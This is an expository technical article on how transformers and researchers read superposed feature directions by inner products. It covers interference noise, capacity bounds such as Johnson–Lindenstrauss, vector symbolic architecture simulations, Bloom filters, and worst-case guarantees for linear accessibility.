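# Reading superposed features in transformers by inner products: how it works and when noise defeats it

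## What it means to read a vector by inner products

A transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day language models, turns text into vectors and computes with them. A vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. One vector often has to hold several pieces of information at once, such as which word is at this position, which word came before it, and what language the text is in. A simple way for the network to combine these pieces is to give each its own vector and add the vectors together.

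To test whether an item is in the sum, we take the inner product of the item's vector with the sum, which means multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. A large result suggests that the item is present, and a result near zero suggests that it is absent. The test is exact if the vectors of all the items are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and language models seem to use many more. When they do, the test has an error that depends on the angles between the directions and on how many items the sum contains.

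### Two sums inside a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It has a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens for the BERT family, an early group of language models. The embeddings have 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in Llama 2 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

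At each position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

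An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, produces a second kind of sum. The head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at each position j by a matrix, which gives a shorter "value vector" v_j.
2. It forms the weighted sum of the value vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, so this is a weighted average.
3. It multiplies the average by a second matrix, which brings it back to d dimensions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

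The head also uses inner products to compute the weights. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can attend to, takes the inner product of the query with each key, and converts these scores into weights. If all the scores are equal, every position gets the same weight and the head returns a plain average of the context.

The vectors that make up these sums are easy to list in a model's first layer, because each value vector is a fixed matrix times an embedding (plus whatever marks the position). In deeper layers, the sums also include directions that earlier layers added and nobody has labelled, so a researcher must estimate those directions before testing for them. Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights,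 up to a variable scaling. A common scale factor doesn't change the ratios between readouts.

### The readout, term by term

Write the vector as

x = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_m u_m

where u_j is the feature direction of item j, scaled to length one, and a_j is the strength with which the item is present. For an absent item a_j is zero. The full list u_1, …, u_m is the dictionary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation of this form linear. They add that the strengths a_j are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, so that only the last step, from strengths to vector, is linear.

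Now take the inner product with u_i. A unit vector has inner product 1 with itself, and the inner product of two different unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. So

u_i · x = a_i + Σ_{j ≠ i} a_j cos(u_i, u_j)

The first term is the wanted coefficient. The second is the interference, the part of the readout that comes from other items.

A dictionary of three items, *cat*, *red* and *Paris*, shows how reading by inner products can go wrong. Suppose the sum contains *cat* and *red* but not *Paris*. If the directions are orthogonal, say (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 1, 0) and the readouts are 1, 1 and 0. Now suppose the directions overlap a little, with cosine 0.1 between *cat* and *red*, 0.2 between *cat* and *Paris*, and −0.1 between *red* and *Paris*. The readout for *Paris* becomes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 rather than 0, which is a harmless error.

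| Contents of the sum | *cat* | *red* | *Paris* (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* + *red*, orthogonal directions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *cat* + *red*, overlapping directions | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 *cat* + 0.5 *red*, overlapping directions | 3.05 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| the same, but with cosine −0.1 between *cat* and *red* | 2.95 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Unequal strengths cause more serious errors. In the third row, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive for *Paris*, though a threshold of 0.7 would still classify every item correctly. In the last row no threshold works, because *Paris*, which is absent, scores higher than *red*, which is present but weak. Any threshold low enough to detect *red* therefore also gives a false positive for *Paris*.

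The vector used for reading need not equal the one used for writing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a separate probe vector v_i and write the general readout as the sum of the signal (v_i · u_i) a_i, the cross-talk from other items, and a residual from any part of x the dictionary leaves out. For *cat*, *red* and *Paris* in three dimensions, there is a probe perpendicular to the *cat* and *red* directions that reads *Paris* without interference. Such probes exist for every item as long as the directions are linearly independent, which requires m to be no larger than d. When m exceeds d, a linear readout can move interference from some items to others but cannot remove it for all of them.

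Transformers themselves use inner products to read vectors, as do the researchers who look inside them. Each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and a matrix multiplication is a batch of inner products. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) therefore treats the weight vectors of attention and feed-forward layers as probes. If a feature is present as a direction, the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

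### Why random directions barely overlap

In two or three dimensions a pair of random arrows can meet at almost any angle. In thousands of dimensions nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. The easiest case to calculate is the one in *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018), where every coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d, each with probability one half. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, and each term is +1/d or −1/d with equal chance. The mean is therefore zero. Each term has variance 1/d², the d variances add up to 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is

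1/√d

For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016. For d = 768 it is 0.036. Nothing depends on the coordinates being signs: *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same scaling for independent coordinates with mean zero and finite fourth moments. (Luisto gives 1/√d as the "expected" cosine. That is the typical size; positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average is zero.)

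Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a geometric version in *Mathematics of Data Science*. In high dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. For large dimension d, the share farther than p from the equatorial plane is at most (1/p) exp(−(d − 1)p²/2). With d = 4,096 and p = 0.1, this bound is roughly one part in 80 million. A randomly chosen second direction will nearly always be near the equator of the first.

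The noise in an inner product depends on the dimension of the space where it is computed. According to Elhage and colleagues' account of transformer circuits, a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. At 64 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/8, eight times as large as at 4,096. Comparing a query with a key is therefore much noisier than a test on the full residual stream, unless training has arranged the directions to suit the comparison.

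Trained embeddings are also not random vectors, and some are far from orthogonal. Luisto measured the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in several models. The mean is 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.53 in DistilBERT, and only 0.02 in RoBERTa-base. Guha found that dozens of open models fall into two groups, one with cosines clustered tightly around zero and another with widely spread cosines whose mean is well above zero. Nearly all models in the second group use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

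A mean cosine of 0.27 has a large effect on the readout. Suppose that four tokens are present, each with strength 1, and that every pair of embeddings has cosine exactly 0.27. Each present token then reads 1 + 3 × 0.27 = 1.81, and each absent token reads 4 × 0.27 = 1.08. A threshold of 0.5 would report the whole vocabulary as present. The two values still differ by 0.73, so a higher threshold can separate them. Subtracting the average embedding from the probes removes most of the common offset. Without that step, the threshold has to change with the number of tokens present.

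### How many directions fit

Exact orthogonality allows only d directions, but many more can fit if some overlap is tolerable. Suppose the cosine between any two unit vectors in a set must lie between −ε and ε, for a fixed tolerance ε. For the random sign vectors above, a Chernoff bound (a standard estimate for rare deviations of a sum) shows that a given pair violates this tolerance with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). A set of N vectors has about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of violations is less than one as long as N stays below exp(dε²/4). Some set of N vectors must therefore have no violations. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) likewise finds that the number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

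The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the usual reference for this fact. In the form Luisto quotes, a linear map can take any N points into d dimensions while changing every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided d exceeds 8 ln(N)/ε². If those points are the origin and a large set of orthogonal unit vectors, the map sends the unit vectors to nearly orthogonal ones.

"Exponentially many" can mislead, because the exponent contains ε², so the guaranteed number falls quickly as ε shrinks. At d = 4,096, the simple argument above guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions for ε = 0.2, about 28,000 for ε = 0.1, and only 13 for ε = 0.05, which is useless because 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions exist anyway. The lemma is weaker still in small models, and Luisto calculates that at d = 768 and a tolerance of about one third, it guarantees only 13 directions. These figures are lower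 bounds, and Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions are achievable in practice at d = 768 with a tolerance of 0.1.

Guha studied how much better than random a deliberate arrangement can be. He started with between 2,000 and 32,000 random vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and adjusted them to shrink the largest cosine. From a formula fitted to the results, he estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million directions at a tolerance of 0.0645, while the formula for random vectors gives 277. The estimate of 40 million deserves some caution because it extrapolates to more than a thousand times the size of the largest set he tested, and his simpler one-constant formula would give about two billion for the same model.

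There is also a problem with using the model's 32,000-token vocabulary as evidence that training packs vectors better than chance. Guha's tolerance of 0.0645 is the mean plus two standard deviations of the measured cosines, so some pairs exceed it, whereas the figure of 277 applies when no pair may exceed it. Calculated Guha's way, the tolerance for random vectors at d = 4,096 would be about 0.031, which is tighter than for the trained ones.

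Choosing the directions carefully mainly removes the pairs that overlap most. It cannot make the typical overlap much smaller than it is for random directions. Shi and colleagues restate a classical result that, for m unit vectors in d dimensions with m larger than d, the mean squared cosine over all pairs is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0146, compared with 0.0156 for random vectors.

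### Many directions, few items at once

Under the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues describe in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions, and it tolerates or filters out the resulting interference. In their earlier paper on transformer circuits, they estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, so demand for those dimensions is high. Shi and colleagues define superposition more strictly, requiring that the directions overlap and that some decoder recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

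The second condition is needed because even well-separated directions can cancel. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, which is as widely as three directions in a plane can be spread. If only one item is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are −1/2. If all three are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and x is zero, which no method can distinguish from an empty sum. The two cases use the same dictionary and differ only in the number of items present.

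The size of the dictionary, m, and the number of items present at once, k, affect the readout differently. The interference in an item's readout has one term for each other item present, and absent items contribute nothing. With one item present at strength 1, an absent item's readout is a single cosine, typically 0.016 at d = 4,096, whether the dictionary has five thousand entries or five million. With random directions and equal strengths, the interference grows roughly as √(k/d). Dictionary size matters less directly, because a larger dictionary forces some overlap between directions and adds more absent items to test, any of which may cross the threshold by chance.

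This is why sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any given input, matters so much to the hypothesis. The idea is older than its application to transformers. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) builds word vectors by adding up random vectors for features and recovers how often a feature occurred from an inner product, on the grounds that the other vectors contribute almost nothing to the result. Each of these contributions is small, but whether their sum is also small depends on k.

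The symbols used so far, with two more that matter once attention is involved, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| d | dimensions of the residual stream | 768 (smallest GPT-2) to 12,288 (GPT-3) |
| m | size of the dictionary or vocabulary | tens of thousands of tokens; unknown for features |
| k | number of items present in one vector | changes with the input |
| n | length of the context, in tokens | changes with the input |
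| d_head | dimensions inside one attention head | 64 or 128 |

When an attention head spreads its weight evenly over a context of n tokens, k can be as large as n, and each occurrence of a token has a weight of only 1/n in the average.

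## Recovering a few random vectors from their sum

Reading a sum by inner products is easiest to analyse when the directions are random and every item has the same strength. Suppose we draw a dictionary of m unit vectors independently at random, choose k of them without looking at their directions, and add them to get x. We then take the inner product of x with each vector in the dictionary and report that item as present if the readout exceeds 1/2. If the vectors were orthogonal, the readout would be 0 for an absent item and 1 for a present one, so the threshold is halfway between the two.

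Researchers in hyperdimensional computing have studied this case since the 1990s. They represent each symbol by a long random vector and a set of symbols by the sum of their vectors, called a bundle. A "vector symbolic architecture" is one choice of vectors and operations.

### The noise in one readout

Suppose that the item we test is absent. Its readout is then a sum of k cosines, one for each item in x. Each cosine has mean zero and variance 1/d, and the k variances add up, so the readout has mean zero and standard deviation

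√(k/d)

If the item is present, its own vector contributes exactly 1 and the other k − 1 items contribute noise with standard deviation √((k − 1)/d), almost the same as when the item is absent.

Geometry gives the same result. The k vectors are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their sum x has a length of about √k. An absent item's direction is independent of x, so its cosine with x is typically about 1/√d. Multiplying the length by the cosine gives an inner product of about √(k/d).

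Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derive the same law as a signal-to-noise ratio of √(d/k). They show that for large k, accuracy is the same whether the vectors' coordinates are Gaussian, random signs or complex numbers with random phases. It is also the same when most coordinates are set to zero, because the signal and the noise shrink together. Their simulations fit the theory closely. The formula also covers noise from outside the sum. Random noise with the same variance per coordinate as one item's vector reduces accuracy as much as adding one more item.

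In high dimensions the readout follows a normal distribution closely, because it is a sum of many small independent terms. Write Q(t) for the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than t standard deviations. The threshold of 1/2 lies √(d/k)/2 standard deviations above zero, so the false-positive rate is

Q(√(d/k)/2)

and the miss rate is Q(√(d/(k − 1))/2), which is slightly lower. With d = 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of m = 100,000 items, this gives the following expected numbers of errors:

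| Items present (k) | Noise | Distance to threshold, in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Absent items reported | Present items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 10.1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.07% | 69 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 15.6% | 15,400 | 156 |

With 100 items present, each test is still very reliable, but there are 99,900 absent items to test, so even an error rate of 0.07% produces 69 false positives. With 1,000 items present, the individual tests are poor too. The readout returns 844 of the present items along with 15,400 absent ones, so only about 5% of the items it returns are correct.

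### How many dimensions are enough

To find the dimension at which errors become unlikely across the whole dictionary, start from a standard bound on the normal tail, Q(t) ≤ ½ exp(−t²/2). With t = √(d/k)/2, the error probability of a single test is at most ½ exp(−d/(8k)). There are m tests, and the chance that at least one goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most (m/2) exp(−d/(8k)). If we choose

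d = 8k ln(m/δ)

this sum equals δ/2. The chance of any error, false positive or miss, is then below δ.

The formula is conservative. For d = 4,096, m = 100,000 and δ = 1%, it gives a limit of 31 items, but the chance of any error at that limit is only about 0.05%. Using the normal tail instead of the bound raises the limit to 37.

The required dimension doubles when k doubles but grows only logarithmically with m. With k = 10 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 1,290 dimensions for a dictionary of 100,000 entries and 2,030 for a dictionary of a billion, so a dictionary 10,000 times as large needs 57% more dimensions. This assumes that the items are chosen independently of their directions. A set chosen for its unfavorable overlaps can be much harder to recover.

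### A fixed threshold or the highest scores

A threshold of 1/2 is a poor choice when absent items outnumber present ones by a thousand to one, because it makes the rates of false positives and misses nearly equal. With k = 100, raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts expected false positives from 69 to 1.6 and raises expected misses from 0.06 to 1.2.

Another option is to report the k items with the highest scores. The list then contains exactly as many false positives as misses, and the cut-off adapts to the interference in the particular sum. By the same normal approximation, the list contains between one and two wrong entries when k = 100 and about 670 when k = 1,000. A better cut-off helps a lot only when the scores of items in the sum barely overlap with the scores of the other items.

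Taking the k highest scores requires knowing k. If all strengths are 1, the squared length of x is a good estimate of k, because its mean is k and its standard deviation is about k√(2/d), or 2% of k at d = 4,096.

Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, work out the error probability for ranking. Take one present item and one absent item. The difference between their scores has mean 1 and variance (2k − 1)/d, since the variances of the two noise terms add up. The absent item therefore outranks the present one with probability Q(√(d/(2k − 1))). If there are N absent items, there are Nk such pairs, and the chance that every present item outranks every absent one is about

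1 − Nk Q(√(d/(2k − 1)))

as long as the result is close to 1.

Ranking tolerates more noise than a fixed threshold at 1/2. The threshold fails if a single score is off by 1/2, whereas a ranking fails only if the errors in two scores add up to 1, which is less likely. This changes the exponent of the tail bound from d/(8k) to d/(4k). Frady and colleagues therefore find that about 4k ln(m/(2ε)) dimensions are enough to pick one correct item out of m candidates with error probability ε. An older analysis by Tony Plate, who developed one of the first vector symbolic architectures, required every present item to score above a threshold and every absent item below it, and arrived at 8k ln(m/ε). Frady and colleagues point out that Plate counted some harmless cases as errors, since an absent item may cross the threshold and still score lower than the correct one.

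If we know that an item is present and only have to identify it, we can pick the candidate with the highest score. If there may be nothing to find, we also need a threshold for rejecting all the candidates, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Testing a residual stream for a feature usually requires a threshold, because the feature may be absent.

### When some items are fainter than others

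So far every item has had strength 1. If item j has strength a_j, the noise in the readout of item i is

√(Σ_{j ≠ i} a_j²) / √d

which is the length of the rest of the sum divided by √d. Because the strengths enter as squares, a few strong items can dominate. One item of strength 20 makes as much noise as 400 items of strength 1.

Suppose that x contains two items, one of strength 20 and one of strength 1, in 4,096 dimensions. The noise from the strong item is 20/64, or about 0.31, so a threshold of 1/2 lets through about 5,500 of the 100,000 absent items. Taking the two highest scores also fails, because about 70 absent items will score higher than the faint item even if its readout is exactly 1.

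We can still recover the faint item, but this requires a second round of inner products. The strong item's readout is 20 with an error of about 0.016, so we can subtract 20 times its vector from x and test what is left. The noise then drops from 0.31 to about 0.016, and the faint item stands out clearly.

When items have unequal strengths, it makes sense to set the threshold as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. With a threshold of 5.2 standard deviations, there is about a 1% chance that any of 100,000 absent items exceeds it. At d = 4,096, this threshold is 0.08 times the length of x. To be missed only 2% of the time, an item needs a strength of about 0.11 times the length of x. If all items are equally strong, about 80 can meet this condition at once. Multiplying the whole sum by a constant, as an attention head does when it averages instead of adding, doesn't change which items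 meet this condition.

Frady and colleagues study networks that multiply the stored vector by a factor slightly below one each time a new item arrives. Older items fade and make room for new ones, so the network keeps a buffer of the recent past. With a factor of 0.99, the squared strengths never add up to more than about 50, however long the sequence, so the noise formula gives a noise level that levels off at 0.11 for d = 4,096. An item from 100 steps ago has strength 0.37, more than three times the noise. After about 220 steps, an item's strength has fallen to the noise level.

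### What simulations of bundles found

Gallant and Okaywe start with an example small enough to check by hand. They give five words random sign vectors in ten dimensions and add the vectors for *smart* and *girl*. They then take the inner product of the sum with each word's vector and divide by ten, which is equivalent to scaling the vectors to unit length. The result is 1.2 for both *smart* and *girl*, and −0.8, −0.4 and 0.4 for the three absent words. The predicted noise for k = 2 summed words in d = 10 dimensions is 0.45, so errors of this size are normal. With six summed words in 1,000 dimensions, the noise falls to 0.08 and the test is nearly certain to identify the words correctly.

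Their larger simulations add k random sign vectors, rank these together with N other random vectors, and vary the dimension. They ran 200 trials for 20 items and 100 trials for 100 items. For 1,000 items, they used only the formula. The last column gives Plate's bound as Gallant and Okaywe calculate it.

| Items in the sum | Other vectors | Dimensions for 90% of the top k to be correct (simulated) | Dimensions for no errors in 98% of trials (simulated) | The same, from the formula | Plate's bound, 1% error |
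|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 350 | 900 | 899 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 6,927 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | – | – | 90,000 | 148,000 |

The formula agrees closely with the simulations, and so does the normal approximation behind the table for d = 4,096. For 100 items in 2,500 dimensions, the approximation predicts that 90% of the top 100 will be correct, which is what Gallant and Okaywe measured. Eliminating the remaining 10% of errors takes more than twice as many dimensions. For 1,000 items among a million others, the formula requires about seven times the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3.

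Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, ran a similar experiment on eleven architectures. They drew between 2 and 50 vectors from a dictionary of 1,000, combined them, retrieved the same number of highest-scoring entries, and counted how many were correct. They repeated this ten times for every combination of settings, in up to 1,156 dimensions. The dimension necessary for 99% accuracy grew roughly in a straight line with the number of items, and the slope depended on the architecture. For 15 items, almost perfect retrieval took these numbers of dimensions:

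| Vectors and how they are combined | Dimensions for 15 items |
|---|---|
| Sparse 0/1 vectors, logical OR | 320 |
| Complex numbers of length one, keeping only the angle of the sum | 330 |
| Signs, plain addition | 470 |
| Gaussian coordinates, addition and rescaling | 510 |
| Uniform coordinates, addition with values cut off at ±1 | 640 |
| Dense 0/1 vectors, majority vote | 750 |
| Signs, addition and rounding back to signs | 790 |

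Plain sums are the relevant case for a residual stream, and the normal approximation predicts about 515 dimensions for them, close to the measured 470 and 510. Each complex dimension contributes two real coordinates to the inner product, so the result for complex numbers is consistent with the rule that all random vectors perform alike. Schlegel and colleagues warn that memory per dimension differs greatly between architectures.

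In another run, they fixed the number of items at ten and enlarged the dictionary. The required dimension grew with the logarithm of the dictionary's size in every architecture, and the architectures ranked in the same order as before. They also tested sums of pairs, such as *currency* joined with *dollar*. Binding turns each pair into a new vector that is typically nearly orthogonal to both of its parts. The architectures with non-sparse vectors needed between 3% fewer and 12% more dimensions for 15 pairs than for 15 single items, so in these architectures a bound pair needs about as many dimensions as one item. The sparse architectures needed 28% or 78% more, depending on the binding operation.

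*Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) describes a test with a much smaller dictionary, which contains only twice as many vectors as the sum, so half of all entries are present. In 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, the scores of absent vectors mostly stayed below even the lower of the similarity thresholds as the sum grew, but present vectors became irretrievable. This would be expected if the similarity measure divides by the length of the sum, because a present item then scores about 1/√k, which shrinks as items are added, while the noise stays at 1/√d. With a fixed threshold, adding items causes misses if the measure divides by this length and false positives if it doesn't, although the ratio of signal to noise is the same either way.

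Frady and colleagues trained the writing and reading vectors of a linear network with 1,000 dimensions to recall items from a random sequence. Its accuracy rose to the level the theory predicts for random vectors, but no higher. Training for too long reduced accuracy on sums of many vectors. However, the items were equally likely and independent, so there were no regularities for the network to learn. Gallant and Okaywe note that knowing which words tend to occur together would improve recognition.

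Frady and colleagues also measure capacity in bits. For sequences of random tokens, item-by-item readout recovers at most about half a bit per dimension. At d = 4,096 that is roughly 2,000 bits, or the information in about 120 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, at 16.6 bits each. The maximum occurs where individual readouts are already fairly unreliable, because until then adding items contributes more information than the extra errors destroy. If some wrong readouts are acceptable, a network can store considerably more than the 37 items it can hold with almost no errors.

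### Proven bounds and the Bloom filter

The calculations above rely on the normal approximation. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang prove bounds without it in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023). They treat a set as a list of m zeros and ones, with a one for each member, and the dictionary as a random matrix that compresses this list to d numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that inner products between compressed lists stay close to those between the originals. The inner product of two original lists is the number of items the two sets share.

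Suppose we want to know the size of the overlap for each of M pairs of sets, where the product of the two set sizes in each pair is at most N. Clarkson and colleagues show that, with a dimension of order N log(M/δ), rounding each inner product to the nearest whole number gives the right answer for all M pairs with probability at least 1 − δ. A membership test is the special case in which one of the sets contains a single item, so N = k. Testing the whole dictionary means M = m, so the dimension is of order k log(m/δ). Rounding to the nearest whole number is the same as using a threshold of 1/2, so their result confirms the form of 8k ln(m/δ), though not the constant 8.

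They prove a bound of the same order for sums in which only the sign of each coordinate is kept. Each coordinate of such a vector agrees with that of a member slightly more often than chance, by an amount of order 1/√k. Under the normal approximation, discarding the magnitudes requires π/2 times as many dimensions, or 57% more. In the experiment by Schlegel and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed rose from 470 to 790, or 68%. Rounding after every addition is much more damaging. Clarkson and colleagues show that after r vectors, each coordinate agrees with that of the first vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. With ten vectors that is 50.1%, barely above chance.

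They also connect bundles to the Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter is an array of b bits, all 0 at the start, with h hash functions, each of which assigns every possible item a fixed but random-looking position in the array. Adding an item sets its h positions to 1. To test for an item, we check whether all h of its positions are 1. An item in the set always passes, so there are no misses. An absent item passes only if other items happen to have set all of its positions. After k additions, a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−hk/b), so the false-positive rate is approximately

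(1 − e^(−hk/b))^h

The best choice of h is (b/k) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 1 and gives a rate of about 0.62^(b/k). A rate of 1% takes fewer than ten bits per item.

Clarkson and colleagues represent each item as a sparse vector with ones at its h positions and zeros elsewhere, and a Bloom filter as the sum of these vectors with every coordinate capped at 1. The inner product of an item's vector with the filter counts how many of the item's positions are set, and the item is reported as present only if the count is h. Since no coordinate is negative, interference can only raise the count, so a Bloom filter can give false positives but never misses a stored item. Random signed vectors produce both kinds of error.

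The Bloom filter also needs fewer bits than a bundle needs dimensions. Roughly 2.1 k ln(m/δ) bits keep the chance of any false positive near δ, while the same formula for a bundle's dimension has a factor of 8 in place of 2.1. With 4,096 bits, 100 items and 28 hash functions, the false-positive rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.07% for inner products in 4,096 dimensions with a threshold of 1/2. With 1,000 items and three hash functions, it is 14%, only slightly below the 15.6% for inner products.

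Much of this advantage comes from the cap. If the vectors are simply added, a position that several items share contributes more than 1 to the score, which can make up for another position that is still 0. An absent item can then reach the full score, so a single inner product isn't enough to determine whether all of an item's positions are set.

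## A guarantee that holds for every combination of features

The error rates for sums of random vectors apply when the features are chosen without regard to their directions. Real inputs may not meet this condition, since features that tend to occur together may overlap, and someone who knows the dictionary could pick a bad combination on purpose. A stricter standard requires the readout to work for every combination of up to k features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this standard raises the required dimension from about k log m to nearly k² log m when each feature has to be read with a single inner product.

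### Storing features and reading them

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models store features as directions. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that x is a weighted sum of feature directions, as assumed so far. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature i has a probe vector v_i whose inner product with x is close to a_i.

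A network can store features linearly without making them linearly accessible. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension, with directions u_1 = 1 and u_2 = −1. Suppose at most one feature is present, with strength 1, so the activation x is 1, −1 or 0. The sign of x identifies the feature. But a linear readout of feature 1 can only multiply x by a fixed number v. It returns v when feature 1 is present, where the correct answer is 1, and −v when feature 2 is present, where the correct answer is 0. For any v, at least one of these readouts is off by at least 1/2.

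The error that Garg and colleagues allow is a fixed tolerance ε:

|v_i · x − a_i| < ε

The guarantee must hold for every feature in the dictionary, present or absent, and for every x that contains at most k features with strengths between −1 and 1. The directions and probes can have any length, but they must be the same for all inputs. If ε is 1/2 and present features have strength 1, a threshold of 1/2 always distinguishes present features from absent ones. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues used a similar criterion in 2024 and called features that meet it "ε-linearly represented".

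### Enough dimensions for every combination

Garg and colleagues show that order k² log m dimensions suffice by using unit vectors as feature directions and each direction as its own probe. Suppose all cosines between different directions are smaller than ε/k in absolute value. At most k other features can contribute to a readout, each with strength at most 1, so the interference is below k × ε/k = ε, whichever features they are.

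Random sign vectors meet this condition if d is large enough. With ε/k as the tolerance, the earlier count of near-orthogonal directions shows that all pairs stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The number of dimensions needed grows as k² because doubling k halves the cosine allowed between each pair of features. Random cosines shrink only as 1/√d, so halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

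For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d, which Garg and colleagues regard as theoretical support for the superposition hypothesis. But the exponent shrinks quickly as k grows. With GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions and ε = 1/2, this argument guarantees about 7 × 10²⁰ directions for k = 4 but only about 2,200 for k = 10, which is fewer than the number of dimensions.

### Ten features that mislead one probe

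The random-set calculation gives a false-positive rate of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ for ten items in 4,096 dimensions, which makes them easy to read. The stricter guarantee, which covers every combination of features, fails for the same ten-item sums. Both results are correct, and a single dictionary is enough to show why.

If we draw m = 100,000 random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions and choose one as the probe, most of its cosines with the others are tiny, but with so many draws a few will lie about four standard deviations from zero. The ten largest cosines are typically between 0.058 and 0.068. If x is the sum of those ten items, the readout is about 0.62 even though the probe's own item is absent, so a threshold of 1/2 gives a false positive. Nine items would be enough, with a readout of 0.56.

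Misses arise in the same way. When the probe's own item is combined with the nine items whose cosines with the probe are most negative, the readout falls from 1 to about 0.44.

Ten items drawn at random almost never do this, because their cosines have mixed signs and mostly cancel. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten items from 100,000, and roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ of these combinations give a false positive for this probe, which is about 2 in every 10²⁴.

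Counting combinations also gives a sharper estimate of the cost. For one combination, all m tests have to succeed, which takes d = 8k ln(m/δ). For every combination, the number of tests is m times the number of ways to choose k items. The logarithm of this number is roughly k times as large as ln m, and so a second factor of k enters the formula. For m = 100,000, strengths of 1, a threshold of 1/2 and a 1% chance of any failure, the sufficient dimensions are:

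| Items present (k) | One combination, chosen in advance | Every combination, by counting them | Every combination, by limiting each cosine to 1/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 220 | 220 |
| 5 | 640 | 2,800 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 9,300 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 2,600 | 33,000 | 88,000 |

At d = 4,096, these formulas allow 31 items for one combination. The limit that holds for every combination is six by the counting argument and four by the cosine argument. For GPT-3's dimensions and k = 10, the counting argument raises the guarantee from 2,200 directions to about 4.6 million. Limiting each cosine separately gives a weaker guarantee because the worst cosines rarely all involve the same probe.

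Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves the cheaper guarantee in a more general form. Fix any set of at most k features, then draw the directions at random. Without outside noise, all readouts are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For ε = 1/2 this is 8k ln(2m/δ), practically the same as the formula for random sets. The strengths can follow any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as it doesn't depend on the directions. Vompa reserves a fraction α of the tolerance for outside noise, which leaves (1 − α)ε for interference and raises the required dimension by a factor of 1/(1 − α)².

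Vompa also ran 40,000 trials in each of many settings, with 2 to 24 active features and up to 512 dimensions. A normal approximation matched the measured failure rates more closely as failures became rarer, which is the case that matters most.

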